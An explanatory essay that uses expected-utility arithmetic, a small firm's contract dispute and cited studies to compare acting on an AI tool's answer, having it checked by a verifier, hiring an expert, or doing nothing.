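# When delegating a decision to an AI tool beats a human expert: accuracy, verification and expected utility

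## The options and the numbers needed to compare them

Delegating a decision to an AI tool means acting on the tool's output instead of on one's own judgement or a hired expert's. Whether that is wise depends on how often the tool and the expert would each be right, how much harm an error would do, and whether somebody is likely to catch it first. Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, can put these factors on one scale, and most of what follows applies it through arithmetic on about ten numbers.

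Suppose a drinks company told a small plastic-bottle maker to expect an order for an extra truckload. The firm made the bottles, but the order never came. The supply contract has a badly drafted clause on leftover stock, which could mean either that the customer must pay for anything the firm made because of a forecast, or that it owes money only for what it formally ordered. If the first reading is right, the firm should send an invoice; otherwise, it should sell the bottles elsewhere, quickly and at a discount.

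The owner has four options. She could use unchecked AI, which means pasting the contract into an AI tool and acting on the answer. She could use checked AI, which means asking somebody to review the AI's answer, acting on it only if that person accepts it, and doing something else if not. She could pay a lawyer. Or she could do nothing and leave the bottles in the warehouse.

Some people use AI without checking its answers, even for real legal problems. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) analyses 153 Reddit accounts of people using AI-generated legal advice. A minority of the writers compared several models' answers or asked other users about the advice before acting. Far more of the accounts don't mention any checking. Some of those writers may have checked without mentioning it, so the accounts give only a rough idea of how common unchecked use is.

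### Expected utility, and why a loss is more than a sum of money

The expected utility of an option is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker who puts the chance of rain at 0.6. Carrying an umbrella is worth 5 whatever the weather, staying dry without one is worth 10, and getting wet is worth 0. Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, and taking it has 5, so the walker should take it. Suppose instead that carrying the umbrella is worth 4, staying dry without it 8, and getting wet 2. The order of preference is the same, but leaving the umbrella at home now has an expected utility of 4.4 and taking it has 4, so the walker should leave it. Comparing options therefore requires knowing how much worse a wrong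 answer is than a right one, not just that it is worse.

The owner can choose any zero point and unit for the utility scale. Adding the same amount to the utility of every outcome, or multiplying every utility and cost by the same positive number, doesn't change the ranking of the options. So she can set doing nothing at 0 and a correct decision at 100.

The remaining number is the utility of a wrong decision, which may not be proportional to the money lost. Suppose the correct decision would leave the firm £10,000 better off than doing nothing, and the wrong one would leave it £25,000 worse off, in legal fees and lost business. In money, the loss is two and a half times the gain. But if £25,000 is most of what the firm has in the bank for wages, the loss in utility is much more than two and a half times the gain.

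Bernoulli (1954), in *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk*, first published in Latin in 1738, made the point with a merchant shipping goods worth 10,000 rubles. Five in a hundred ships sink on the route, and insurance costs 800 rubles. The average loss is 500 rubles, so buying the policy loses money on average. Bernoulli assumed that the utility of an extra ruble is inversely proportional to a person's wealth. On that assumption, the merchant should still buy the policy if he has less than about 5,043 rubles apart from the cargo, but not if he has more.

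How does one find the number for a particular person? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out a method that goes back to Frank Ramsey and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, and it carries over easily to the bottle firm. The owner imagines a gamble that ends in the correct decision with probability p and in the wrong one otherwise, and looks for the p at which she would as soon take the gamble as do nothing. Write G for the utility of a correct decision and L for the disutility of a wrong one. At her point of indifference

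pG − (1 − p)L = 0, so L = G × p / (1 − p).

If she needs a probability of at least 0.8 to accept the gamble, then L = 100 × 0.8 / 0.2 = 400. If she cared only about the money, she would accept any probability above 25/35, or about 0.71. The gap between 0.71 and 0.8 reflects her aversion to the large loss, which L = 400 already includes. If she then requires extra accuracy "to be safe", she counts that aversion twice.

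Stefánsson writes in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk* that expected utility theory is neutral about risk in utility but allows any attitude to risk in money. He also reviews the objections that many people, even on reflection, have preferences between lotteries that no assignment of utilities can reproduce, and that some philosophers consider such preferences perfectly rational. The dominant view among economists is still that the theory is a guide to how people should choose, whatever they actually do.

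The economist Matthew Rabin proved that an expected utility maximiser who would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning $105 at any level of wealth must also refuse an even chance of losing $2,000 or winning any sum. Hardly anybody is that cautious, so nervousness about small bets is a poor guide to L, and the imaginary gamble used to estimate it should be about as large as the real one.

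Costs have to go on the same scale. If £10,000 is worth 100 units, a lawyer's fee of £3,000 is worth about 30. This proportional conversion becomes less accurate as the sums grow, but as Bernoulli noted, it is close for amounts that are small relative to a person's wealth.

### The symbols and the running example

The table gives the quantities and the values they take in the example.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
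|---|---|---|
| a | accuracy of the AI: the probability that its output is correct on this kind of case | left open |
| h | accuracy of the human expert on the same kind of case | 0.95 |
| G | gain: the utility of a correct decision | 100 |
| L | loss: the disutility of a wrong decision | 400 |
| S | stake: G + L | 500 |
| d | detection rate: the probability that the verifier rejects a wrong output | 0.6 |
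| f | false rejection rate: the probability that the verifier rejects a correct output | 0.05 |
| F | fallback value: the expected utility, net of cost, of what the firm does after a rejection | 45 |
| c_A | cost of using the AI | 1 |
| c_V | cost of checking its output | 5 |
| c_H | cost of hiring the expert | 30 |
| – | doing nothing | 0 |

The stake is the whole distance between being right and being wrong, and it makes the sums shorter. An option that is right with probability p and costs c has expected utility

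pG − (1 − p)L − c = pS − L − c.

Each percentage point of accuracy is therefore worth a hundredth of the stake, here 5 units. For the lawyer, the formula gives 0.95 × 500 − 400 − 30 = 45, so hiring her is better than doing nothing, which is worth 0. The fallback value F is also 45 if the firm sends every rejected answer to her. If the firm gave up after a rejection instead, F would be 0. F excludes the costs of the AI and the check because the firm has already incurred them by the time it rejects an answer.

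The same formula gives unchecked AI an expected utility of 500a − 401, where a is the AI's accuracy. An accuracy threshold is the AI accuracy at which two options have equal expected utility. Here, it is the value of a at which 500a − 401 equals the lawyer's 45. The verification gain is the expected utility of checked AI minus that of unchecked AI, and it can be negative.

The accuracy of both the AI and the lawyer depends on the kind of case. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) gave a dispute very like the bottle firm's to lay people, law students, lawyers and six language models. They took the dispute from a real supply contract and hid the clause that settled it, so readers had to infer from the rest of the document what the parties had agreed. On whether the customer had to pay, the models did better than the lawyers and about as well as the lay readers. But on a follow-up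 question about the price in the same contract, none of the 84 model runs that had answered the first question correctly got the right answer. Nearly all of them chose the contract price stated in the first section, while the hidden clause set a different one.

The value h = 0.95 is an assumption, and recent evidence casts doubt on it. Across three such disputes, Arbel and Hoffman's lawyers recovered the hidden term 59% of the time and the models 88%. Stanford's *AI outperforms law professors in blind study* (2026) describes a blind comparison of answers to students' contract law questions, in which 16 law professors preferred the AI's answer to a colleague's 75% of the time. They flagged 3.5% of the AI answers as harmful to a student's learning, compared with 12% of their colleagues' answers.

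Neither result measures exactly what the bottle firm would be buying. The 48 lawyers and judges answered a survey about a hidden clause, whereas the firm's lawyer would have the whole file, could call the client and could read the clause. The professors judged which answer was better for a student, in a field where, as one of the researchers remarked, there often isn't a single right answer. Still, estimating h from the expert's reputation is guesswork. If h turns out to be lower than a, the expert costs more and makes more errors, so the tool is the better choice.

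### Why a verifier needs two rates

A verifier can fail by accepting a wrong answer or by rejecting a correct one. Since an answer is either correct or wrong and the verifier either accepts or rejects it, there are four cases. The table shows each case's probability, its result for the firm, and how often it would occur in 1,000 outputs if the AI's accuracy were 0.9.

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects |
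|---|---|---|
| AI output correct | a(1 − f): the firm gains G (855 cases) | af: the firm gets F (45 cases) |
| AI output wrong | (1 − a)(1 − d): the firm loses L (40 cases) | (1 − a)d: the firm gets F (60 cases) |

The share of verdicts that are right is not enough to describe a verifier, because two verifiers with the same share can let through different numbers of errors. The verifier in the example is right in 855 + 60 of 1,000 cases, or 91.5%, while accepting every answer unread would score 90%. A second verifier who never rejects a correct answer but catches only 15% of the wrong ones is right in 900 + 15 cases, which is also 91.5%. She lets 85 errors through where the first lets through 40, and at the example's stakes the firm is 17.55 units per case worse off with her.

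The single number also changes with the AI's accuracy, even when the verifier stays the same. If the AI were right only half the time, the first verifier, with the same d and f, would score 77.5%. Because d and f describe the verifier herself, verification effectiveness here always means that pair of rates.

Some models of delegation leave out the chance that a checker rejects a correct output. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) analyses a worker who can do a task herself, hand it to an AI, or hand it over and check the result. The model is similar to the one used here, with a benefit from success, a loss from failure, an accuracy for each party and costs. The worker is more likely to catch an error when she puts more effort into checking, but she never rejects a correct output.

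The omission matters when estimating the rate from data. Huang and colleagues fit their model to one clinician reading 38 chest X-ray cases. The clinician alone was right on 44.7% of them, the AI alone on 36.8%, and the clinician with the AI's output on 39.5%. They infer that the clinician detected 9.3% of the AI's errors. But if the clinician also rejected one in five of the AI's correct readings, and redid those cases with the usual 44.7% success, they must have caught about 24% of the errors to reach 39.5%. The three percentages alone therefore can't distinguish a clinician who rarely notices the AI's errors from one who notices more of them but also overrules correct readings too often.

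### What the example takes for granted

The arithmetic so far rests on five simplifications. Later sections relax each of them.

- Outputs are either right or wrong, and every wrong one costs the same. In the bottle case this is already a stretch, since invoicing a customer who owes nothing and selling off bottles that the customer should have paid for are different mistakes with different bills. Graded quality is less of a problem than it looks: Huang and colleagues show that their model keeps its form when expected quality replaces the probability of success.

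- The decision maker knows the rates. Almost nobody does, in the strict sense. Stefánsson's looser standard is that she finds it suitable to act as if she knew them, like a patient who learns that an operation succeeded for 99% of a million people physiologically like her. A firm with a handful of past contracts has nothing so good to go on.

- Accuracy is the same on every case. Arbel and Hoffman tested the six models on 119 recent commercial contracts, and the overall figure of 87% hid a wide split. Where the hidden clause followed the usual market or legal default, the models were right about 94% of the time; where it reversed the default, about 60%. (A model did the sorting into defaults and reversals, so the split is suggestive.) An owner who uses 87% for an unusual clause will be badly overconfident.

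- The expert's errors are independent of the AI's. This is what lets one value of F stand in both right-hand cells of the four-cell table. If the clauses that defeat the AI tend to defeat the lawyer too, her answer is worth less than 45 in just those cases where the verifier was right to reject.

- The verifier wants what the decision maker wants. In the main numerical illustration that Huang and colleagues give, success is worth 8 to the worker and 14 to the institution, and failure costs them 6 and 12, so the worker has less reason to look hard for errors than the institution would like. The same question arises about the AI itself. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, prove that willingness to delegate every possible decision to an agent demands near-perfect agreement in values, while delegating one particular kind of decision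 can pay even when the agent's values differ a good deal, if it is accurate enough. The bottle firm's choice is of the second, narrower sort.

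## Choosing between unchecked AI and a human expert

If nobody is available to check the AI's answer, the owner of the bottle firm can choose between unchecked AI, the lawyer and doing nothing. The expected utilities of the first two are

unchecked AI: aS − L − c_A

expert: hS − L − c_H.

The L cancels when one is subtracted from the other, so unchecked AI is the better choice if and only if

a > h − (c_H − c_A)/S.

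The fraction converts the cost saving into percentage points of accuracy. The lawyer costs 29 units more than the tool, and each percentage point is worth 5 units, so the tool can be 5.8 points less accurate than the lawyer before she becomes the better choice. The accuracy threshold is therefore 0.95 − 0.058 = 0.892.

The AI also has to beat doing nothing, which is worth 0. That requires aS − L − c_A > 0, or

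a > (L + c_A)/S = 401/500 = 0.802.

Here L doesn't cancel, because a firm that does nothing can't lose it. If the AI's accuracy is below 0.802, its advice is worse than no advice. Between 0.802 and 0.892, its advice is better than none but worse than the lawyer's.

An AI with a = 0.90 yields 49 against the lawyer's 45, so the owner should use the tool. At a = 0.89 the tool would yield 44 and she should hire the lawyer, and a few dozen past answers can't distinguish 0.90 from 0.89. But when the options are this close, choosing the wrong one loses little. The difference of 4 units here is worth about £400.

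The tool's average accuracy can be a poor substitute for *a*. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, shows that users who can't see where a tool is unreliable can end up using it there more often than a benchmark average suggests.

### How the stake changes the choice

If G and L are ten times larger and the costs stay the same, the firm still saves 29 units by not hiring the lawyer. But each percentage point of accuracy is now worth 50 units, so the saving makes up for only 0.58 points of lost accuracy. The AI's accuracy threshold rises to 0.944. The lawyer yields 720 units, while the AI with a = 0.90 yields 499.

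The choice flips at the stake where the two options are equal:

S = (c_H − c_A)/(h − a) = 29/0.05 = 580.

That is only 16% above the stake in the example. The result depends heavily on the gap in accuracy. The choice would flip at a stake of 2,900 if a were 0.94, and at 290 if a were 0.85. In the table, L stays at four times G and the stake varies.

| Stake S | Unchecked AI (a = 0.90) | Lawyer (h = 0.95) | a needed to beat the lawyer | a needed to beat doing nothing |
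|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4 | −22.5 | 0.370 | 0.820 |
| 200 | 19 | 0 | 0.805 | 0.805 |
| 500 | 49 | 45 | 0.892 | 0.802 |
| 580 | 57 | 57 | 0.900 | 0.802 |
| 5,000 | 499 | 720 | 0.944 | 0.800 |

When the stake is below 200, the lawyer's fee exceeds the value of her advice, so the owner should compare the AI with doing nothing. At a stake of 50, for example, an AI that is right 70% of the time would be a much better choice than the lawyer, but the owner should use neither.

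The expert's accuracy, h, can't exceed 1, so an AI with an accuracy above 1 − 29/500 = 0.942 beats even an infallible lawyer who charges 30 units. If the stake were ten times larger, the AI would need an accuracy above 0.994.

This assumes that a wrong answer costs the same whoever gives it. If the lawyer's insurer covered half the loss, each of her mistakes would cost the firm 200 instead of 400. Hiring her would then yield 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 200 − 30 = 55, more than the AI's 49. Insurers don't pay for every wrong opinion, so 55 is a little high, but the owner should ask how much of a loss is recoverable from each adviser before using the same L for both.

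### When the AI is at least as accurate as the expert

The advantage of unchecked AI over the expert is (a − h)S + (c_H − c_A). If the AI is cheaper and at least as accurate, this is positive at every stake. A larger stake favors the expert only if the expert is more accurate, so "This is too important to leave to a machine" is a bad argument in this case. If using the AI is also better than doing nothing, the only remaining decision is whether to have its answer checked.

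AI was that accurate in some recent comparisons. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares physicians with several AI systems on the same 150 primary-care cases. The physicians' work was rated poor or very poor in 20.7% of cases, compared with 14.0% for Google's Gemini, 6.7% for OpenAI's GPT and 4.7% for Anthropic's Opus. On a 100-point scale, Opus outscored the physicians by 90.3 to 66.9 on the choice of diagnostic tests and by 86.6 to 61.2 on initial treatment.

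If a poor or very poor verdict counts as an error, the physicians' accuracy h is 0.793, while the models' accuracy a ranges from 0.860 for Gemini to 0.953 for Opus. All three models are more accurate than the physicians, so the rule favours each of them at any stake, provided it costs less. At a very high stake, where fees hardly matter, the physicians' error rate would have to fall from 20.7% to below 4.7% for the rule to favour them over Opus. Sampling error in 150 cases is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

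It is less clear that the verdicts measure the right thing, because a poor verdict doesn't necessarily mean a patient was harmed. Also, a patient who knows a good doctor should use that doctor's h, not the average of a study's participants.

Unchecked AI also does better than the lawyer on the contract disputes that Arbel and Hoffman gave to lawyers and language models. The models were 88% accurate and the lawyers 59%, so the bottle firm's expected value would be 39 with unchecked AI and −135 with the lawyer. A lawyer has to be right at least 86% of the time to be worth her fee. But on the follow-up question about the price, the models' accuracy was near zero, so the expected value of unchecked AI would be about −401.

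AI often does worse than people on more open-ended work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including two of the strongest available, on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports two similar results from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments, and they designed no evaluations that METR's staff found useful. These results don't include the accuracy figures the rule needs, but they are good reason not to apply the medical figures to such work.

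### When one kind of error costs more than the other

A single accuracy figure treats all errors alike. Suppose a clinic screens patients for a disease. A miss, which sends a sick patient home, costs 1,000, and a false alarm, which sends a healthy one for further tests, costs 50. Of all the cases it sees, the AI misses the disease in 1% and raises a false alarm in 9%. A specialist misses it in 3% and raises a false alarm in 2%. The AI is right 90% of the time and the specialist 95%, just as in the bottle example. Their average losses per case, before fees, are

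AI: 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.09 × 50 = 14.5

specialist: 0.03 × 1,000 + 0.02 × 50 = 31.

Although the AI makes twice as many errors as the specialist, it does less than half the damage. Per hundred cases, it has 7 more false alarms and 2 fewer misses, so it does less damage whenever a miss is more than 7/2 = 3.5 times as damaging as a false alarm. Here, a miss is 20 times as damaging.

The person delegating has to decide how bad each of the two errors would be. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2017), in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, illustrate this with a bank that must approve or refuse a card payment. If the bank knows whether the payment is fraudulent, it only needs to know which action is better, but if it is unsure, it also needs to know how much it would lose by refusing an honest payment or approving a fraudulent one. They call working this out "judgment", distinguish it from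 prediction, and assume that it takes human effort.

The balance between misses and false alarms also depends on a tool's threshold for flagging a case. *Screening for Missed Opportunities for Diagnosis in the ED* (2026) tested language models on the records of 288 emergency-department visits. The models were about equally good at separating visits with a missed chance of diagnosis from the rest, but they applied different thresholds when they had to answer yes or no. Two such models can have quite different accuracies even if neither is better at telling the visits apart.

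If a tool gives a reliable probability p that a patient is sick, instead of a yes or no, the clinic can choose its own threshold for follow-up. It should follow up a patient when p × 1,000 > (1 − p) × 50, or when p is above 50/1,050 (about 4.8%). Most patients just above that threshold will be healthy. A clinic that judged the tool by its accuracy would probably set a higher threshold and miss more sick patients.

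The bottle firm's errors also differ in how much harm they do. It could lose the customer over a wrong invoice, whereas a needless sale would lose it only part of the price of one truckload. A tool that tends to recommend selling might therefore be the better choice even if it is wrong more often.

### Why a time horizon is a poor guide to a

Someone looking for a general figure for an AI's accuracy is likely to come across METR's time horizons. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure, which is the time humans typically take to complete tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and runs the model on the same tasks. It then fits a curve that predicts the model's success rate from the human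 time. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the horizons in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They found that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles about every 3.6 months, as Faisal reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026). But a 50% success rate is far below both 0.802 and 0.892. With a = 0.5, unchecked AI would be worth −151 to the bottle firm. A horizon of a working week therefore doesn't justify acting on a model's unchecked answer to a week-long problem.

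A 50% success rate, though, still beats doing nothing when L is less than G − 2c_A, which is 98 in the example's units. In programming, a failure that is noticed at once may waste only a little time. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help, and fail 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the running of trained models. None of these success rates, including the 79% in the title, would be high enough for the bottle firm. But if a failure loses 10 and a success gains 100, the threshold for beating doing nothing is 11/110, or 0.1, and all of them exceed it.

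METR also reports horizons at 80% success, which is close to the bottle firm's threshold of 0.802. These are much shorter than the 50% horizons. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR's first estimates in late 2025 were 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. Extending the same curve to 0.892 gives about 8 minutes. If the curve had the same slope for a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, or one working week, that model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of a little under four hours and 89.2% of the time on tasks of about an hour.

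Those extrapolations are rough. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimates the curve from 228 tasks and 26 AIs and finds that difficulty for AI hardly increases as tasks go from 2 to 30 minutes of human time. The 8-minute figure falls in that range, so it could be far from the true value.

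The human times are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were wrong by as much as people's speeds differ.

AI tools also perform less well on ordinary work than on test tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared 80% horizons on real work inside OpenAI and Google with estimates extrapolated from METR's data. The extrapolations were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. According to Faisal, Naam put the real horizons at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google. The exact ratios are uncertain because Naam converted between the two measures using a general index of AI capability, which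 critics doubt is the right one. But METR itself warns that its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work, and expects horizons to differ between fields by several orders of magnitude.

The owner also needs to know h, how often a competent person gets the work right, and even a perfectly measured horizon would not include it. For most tasks, METR averages the times of only the people who succeeded, so the horizon measures how long the work takes them.

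## Choosing whether to have the AI's output checked

Suppose the owner of the bottle firm knows a retired purchasing manager who will check the AI's answer against the contract for £500, or 5 units. He rejects 60% of wrong answers and 5% of correct ones. The owner acts on the answer if he accepts it and goes to the lawyer if he rejects it. The lawyer's advice is worth 45 units after the lawyer's fee.

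### What a check adds

Weighting the results in the earlier table of four cases by their probabilities gives

checked AI: a(1 − f)G − (1 − a)(1 − d)L + [af + (1 − a)d]F − c_A − c_V.

The first term covers the correct answers he accepts, and the second covers the wrong ones he accepts. The expression in square brackets is the probability that he rejects the answer, rightly or wrongly, in which case the firm gets the fallback value F. If the AI's accuracy is 0.90, the sum is 85.5 − 16 + 4.7 − 6 = 68.2. Unchecked AI yields 49 and the lawyer 45, so the check is well worth £500.

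Subtracting the value of unchecked AI leaves the verification gain:

(1 − a)d(L + F) − af(G − F) − c_V.

When the manager catches an error, the firm gets the lawyer's 45 instead of losing 400, an improvement of 445. This happens in 6% of cases and adds 26.7 units on average. When he rejects a correct answer, the firm gets 45 instead of 100. This happens in 4.5% of cases and costs 2.5 units on average. After his fee of 5, the average gain is 19.2 units, or about £1,900.

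The benefit of catching one error is about eight times the loss from wrongly rejecting a correct output, so even a verifier who misses four errors in ten is useful here. Checking becomes a net loss when the verifier catches too few errors to make up for the fee and the wrong rejections.

### Three regions of accuracy

Checking also has to beat going straight to the lawyer, which is worth F. It does so if and only if

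a(1 − f)(G − F) > (1 − a)(1 − d)(L + F) + c_A + c_V.

The left side is what the firm saves by not paying the lawyer when the AI is right and the manager accepts its answer. The right side is what the firm loses when he accepts a wrong answer, plus the costs of the AI and the check. Rejected answers appear on neither side because they go to the lawyer anyway.

Solving for a gives the accuracy threshold between the lawyer and checked AI:

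[(1 − d)(L + F) + c_A + c_V] / [(1 − d)(L + F) + (1 − f)(G − F)] = 184/230.25 = 0.799.

Setting the verification gain to zero gives the threshold between checked and unchecked AI:

[d(L + F) − c_V] / [d(L + F) + f(G − F)] = 262/269.75 = 0.971.

The owner should therefore hire the lawyer if the AI's accuracy is below 0.799, have the manager check the AI's answer if its accuracy is between 0.799 and 0.971, and act on the answer unchecked if its accuracy is higher. Without the manager, the owner would have switched from the lawyer to the AI at an accuracy of 0.892.

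The table shows how the options compare as accuracy rises. The lawyer is worth 45 throughout. The last column gives the detection rate a verifier needs for checking to be the best option, if he charges the same fee and still rejects 5% of correct answers.

| AI accuracy a | Unchecked AI | Checked AI (d = 0.6) | Minimum d for checking to be best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −101 | −0.9 | 0.86 |
| 0.70 | −51 | 22.2 | 0.77 |
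| 0.80 | −1 | 45.2 | 0.60 |
| 0.892 | 45 | 66.4 | 0.155 |
| 0.90 | 49 | 68.2 | 0.17 |
| 0.95 | 74 | 79.7 | 0.34 |
| 0.97 | 84 | 84.3 | 0.57 |
| 0.98 | 89 | 86.6 | 0.86 |
| 0.99 | 94 | 88.9 | none |

The minimum d is lowest at an accuracy of 0.892, where the lawyer and the unchecked AI are equally good. If d is below about 0.155, checking isn't the best option at any accuracy. The manager's check is worth most at 0.892, where it adds 21.4 units. Similarly, *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* (Böttcher and Felder, 2025) shows that a medical test is worth most to a doctor who would otherwise be indifferent between treating and not treating.

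Acting on the unchecked advice of an AI with an accuracy of 0.70 yields −51, which is much worse than doing nothing. But if the verifier catches at least 77% of the AI's errors, using the AI with a check is better than going straight to the lawyer, because the firm then pays the lawyer only for the answers the verifier rejects.

### How many errors verifiers catch

Can a verifier catch 77% of errors while rejecting no more than 5% of correct answers? Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, measured what share of errors several AI verifiers caught under the same 5% limit. The verifiers judged solutions to competition and research mathematics problems without seeing the reference solutions. The results below are for gpt-oss-120b, an open model the researchers chose because it was relatively weak.

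| Method | Wrong solutions rejected, across three benchmarks |
|---|---|
| A single judgement | 0–54% |
| Voting over repeated judgements | 36–69% |
| OSVerify | 58–85% |
| OSVerify with extra training | 62–90% |

A zero means the verifier could stay within the limit only by accepting everything. OSVerify, the researchers' own method, first goes through the solution piece by piece and lists possible errors, then judges whether each is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution.

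Every method except the single judgement scored above 0.155 on all three benchmarks. Only OSVerify reached 0.77, but it fell short of that on the research-level problems, where even the trained version caught only 62% of the wrong solutions. Stronger models would probably do better on the same problems. However, the researchers set each verifier's cutoff using solutions they already knew to be right or wrong, and the owner has no such set of contract answers.

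The checking procedure can matter as much as the model. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory. Twelve rounds of checks with Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found no error in it. OSVerify, using an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then found one. This is a single case, reported by one of OSVerify's developers.

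### What an acceptance is worth

Once the manager has accepted the answer, the probability that it is correct is

a(1 − f) / [a(1 − f) + (1 − a)(1 − d)] = 0.855/0.895 = 0.955,

up from 0.90. It would rise much further if he let fewer errors through. With d = 0.9, for example, it would be 0.988.

An accepted answer is less likely to be correct when the AI is usually wrong. If only one answer in ten were correct, the same verifier's acceptance would raise the probability that an answer is correct from 0.10 to just 0.21. An expert would then have to read about five accepted answers to find a correct one.

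These probabilities also explain the three regions. With the lawyer available at 45, the owner should act on an answer only if its probability of being correct is at least (L + F)/S = 0.89. If the AI's accuracy is below 0.773, even an accepted answer falls short of that threshold, so even a free check wouldn't help. If the accuracy is above 0.990, even a rejected answer exceeds the threshold, so she should ignore the verdict. Between these two values, she should act on accepted answers and use the lawyer for rejected ones. The costs of the AI and the check narrow this range to 0.799–0.971.

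All this assumes that the verifier judges the whole answer. With a long report, he may have time to check only a few of its claims. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, calculated how much a pass then raises the probability that the report is reliable. They assumed that half of all reports are entirely reliable, that the rest contain two false claims each, and that the verifier checks five claims at random and judges them perfectly. In a report of 10 claims, a pass raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.82. In a report of 80 claims, a pass raises it only to 0.53. The longer reports also pass more often, 94% of the time compared with 61%, because the five claims checked are less likely to include a false one.

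To keep the probability at 0.8 or more after a pass, the verifier would have to check 5 claims out of 10 or 40 out of 80. The decline is much smaller if the number of false claims grows with the report's length. When a fifth of the claims in an unreliable report were false, the probability fell only from 0.82 to 0.76.

In the bottle firm's formula, checking five claims gives a detection rate of 0.78 for the short report and 0.12 for the long one. If the AI's accuracy is 0.90, a £500 check would add 29.6 units for the short report and 0.4 for the long one. An owner who wants a useful check should therefore ask the AI for a short answer.

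### What to do after a rejection

So far, the firm has taken every rejected answer to the lawyer. It could also discard the answer and do nothing, or ask the AI again.

If the manager discards rejected answers instead of sending those cases to the lawyer, F is zero, and checked AI yields 63.5 instead of 68.2 at an accuracy of 0.90. The difference is small because he rejects only 10.5% of answers. The fallback matters more when the AI is less accurate, because he rejects more answers. At an accuracy of 0.70, he rejects 21.5%, and the lawyer adds 9.7 units per case, provided she is as accurate on rejected cases as on others.

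Asking the AI again is the cheapest way to get another answer. Suppose that the check and the second attempt are free, that the second attempt is independent of the first, and that the owner acts on it without another check. The fallback value is then aS − L. Substituting this into the verification gain turns L + F into aS and G − F into (1 − a)S, so the gain becomes

a(1 − a)S(d − f).

This is positive whenever d exceeds f, so any verifier who rejects wrong answers more often than correct ones helps at least slightly. In the example, the gain is 24.75 units, or 19.6 after accounting for the check and the occasional second attempt. Using the lawyer as the fallback gains slightly less, 19.2, because the lawyer is worth 45 units and unchecked AI is worth 49.

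Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) prove a matching result for robots in the appendix of *Learn from What We HAVE*. Their robot generates several possible actions, such as pushing or pulling a door, and a verifier picks one. This beats taking the first action if and only if the verifier's accuracy on good actions and its accuracy on bad ones add up to more than 1. In the symbols used here, that means (1 − f) + d > 1, or d > f. With two candidate actions, their formula simplifies to a success rate of a + a(1 − a)(d − f), which is also the accuracy from asking the AI again after a rejection. If the generator and the verifier are each right 90% of the time, the second candidate cuts failures from 10% to about 3%.

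The owner could also keep asking the AI for answers until the manager accepts one. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) point out that accuracy then approaches the probability that an accepted answer is correct, which is 0.955 in the example. They tested 144 pairings of language models, in which one solved problems and the other checked the answers, with up to ten attempts per problem. The difference between the probability that an accepted answer was correct and the solver's own accuracy predicted the improvement well.

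No number of attempts can raise accuracy above that limit, and in practice extra attempts can lower it. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models write programs until one passed a set of tests. A correct program scored 1 point, a faulty one that passed lost between 0 and 8 points, and a run in which nothing passed scored 0. Even with no penalty for extra attempts, the best number of attempts was often below ten, because problems that take many attempts tend to be hard, and a program that passes on a hard problem is more likely to be faulty. When the penalty for faulty programs was high and the model was weak, the best number could be zero.

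Assuming that a second attempt is independent is also too optimistic for contracts. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, asked models whether a contract supported, contradicted or didn't mention a given statement. When they sent Gemini 3.5 Flash the same request 12 times, it gave 12 identical answers on each of 30 contracts. They also asked four models questions about 93 other contracts, 12 times each with varied wording. Between 42% and 74% of each model's errors came from questions it got wrong in the same way every time. Taking the majority of three answers changed accuracy by about one percentage point at most, and usually for the worse.

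Suppose half of the AI's errors in the bottle example are of this persistent kind, and the manager catches them as often as the others. After a rejection, the second answer would be right only 68% of the time. Acting on it would be worth −63, which is much worse than discarding it. The owner should ask again only if somebody will check the new answer too, or she has reason to think the first error was a fluke.

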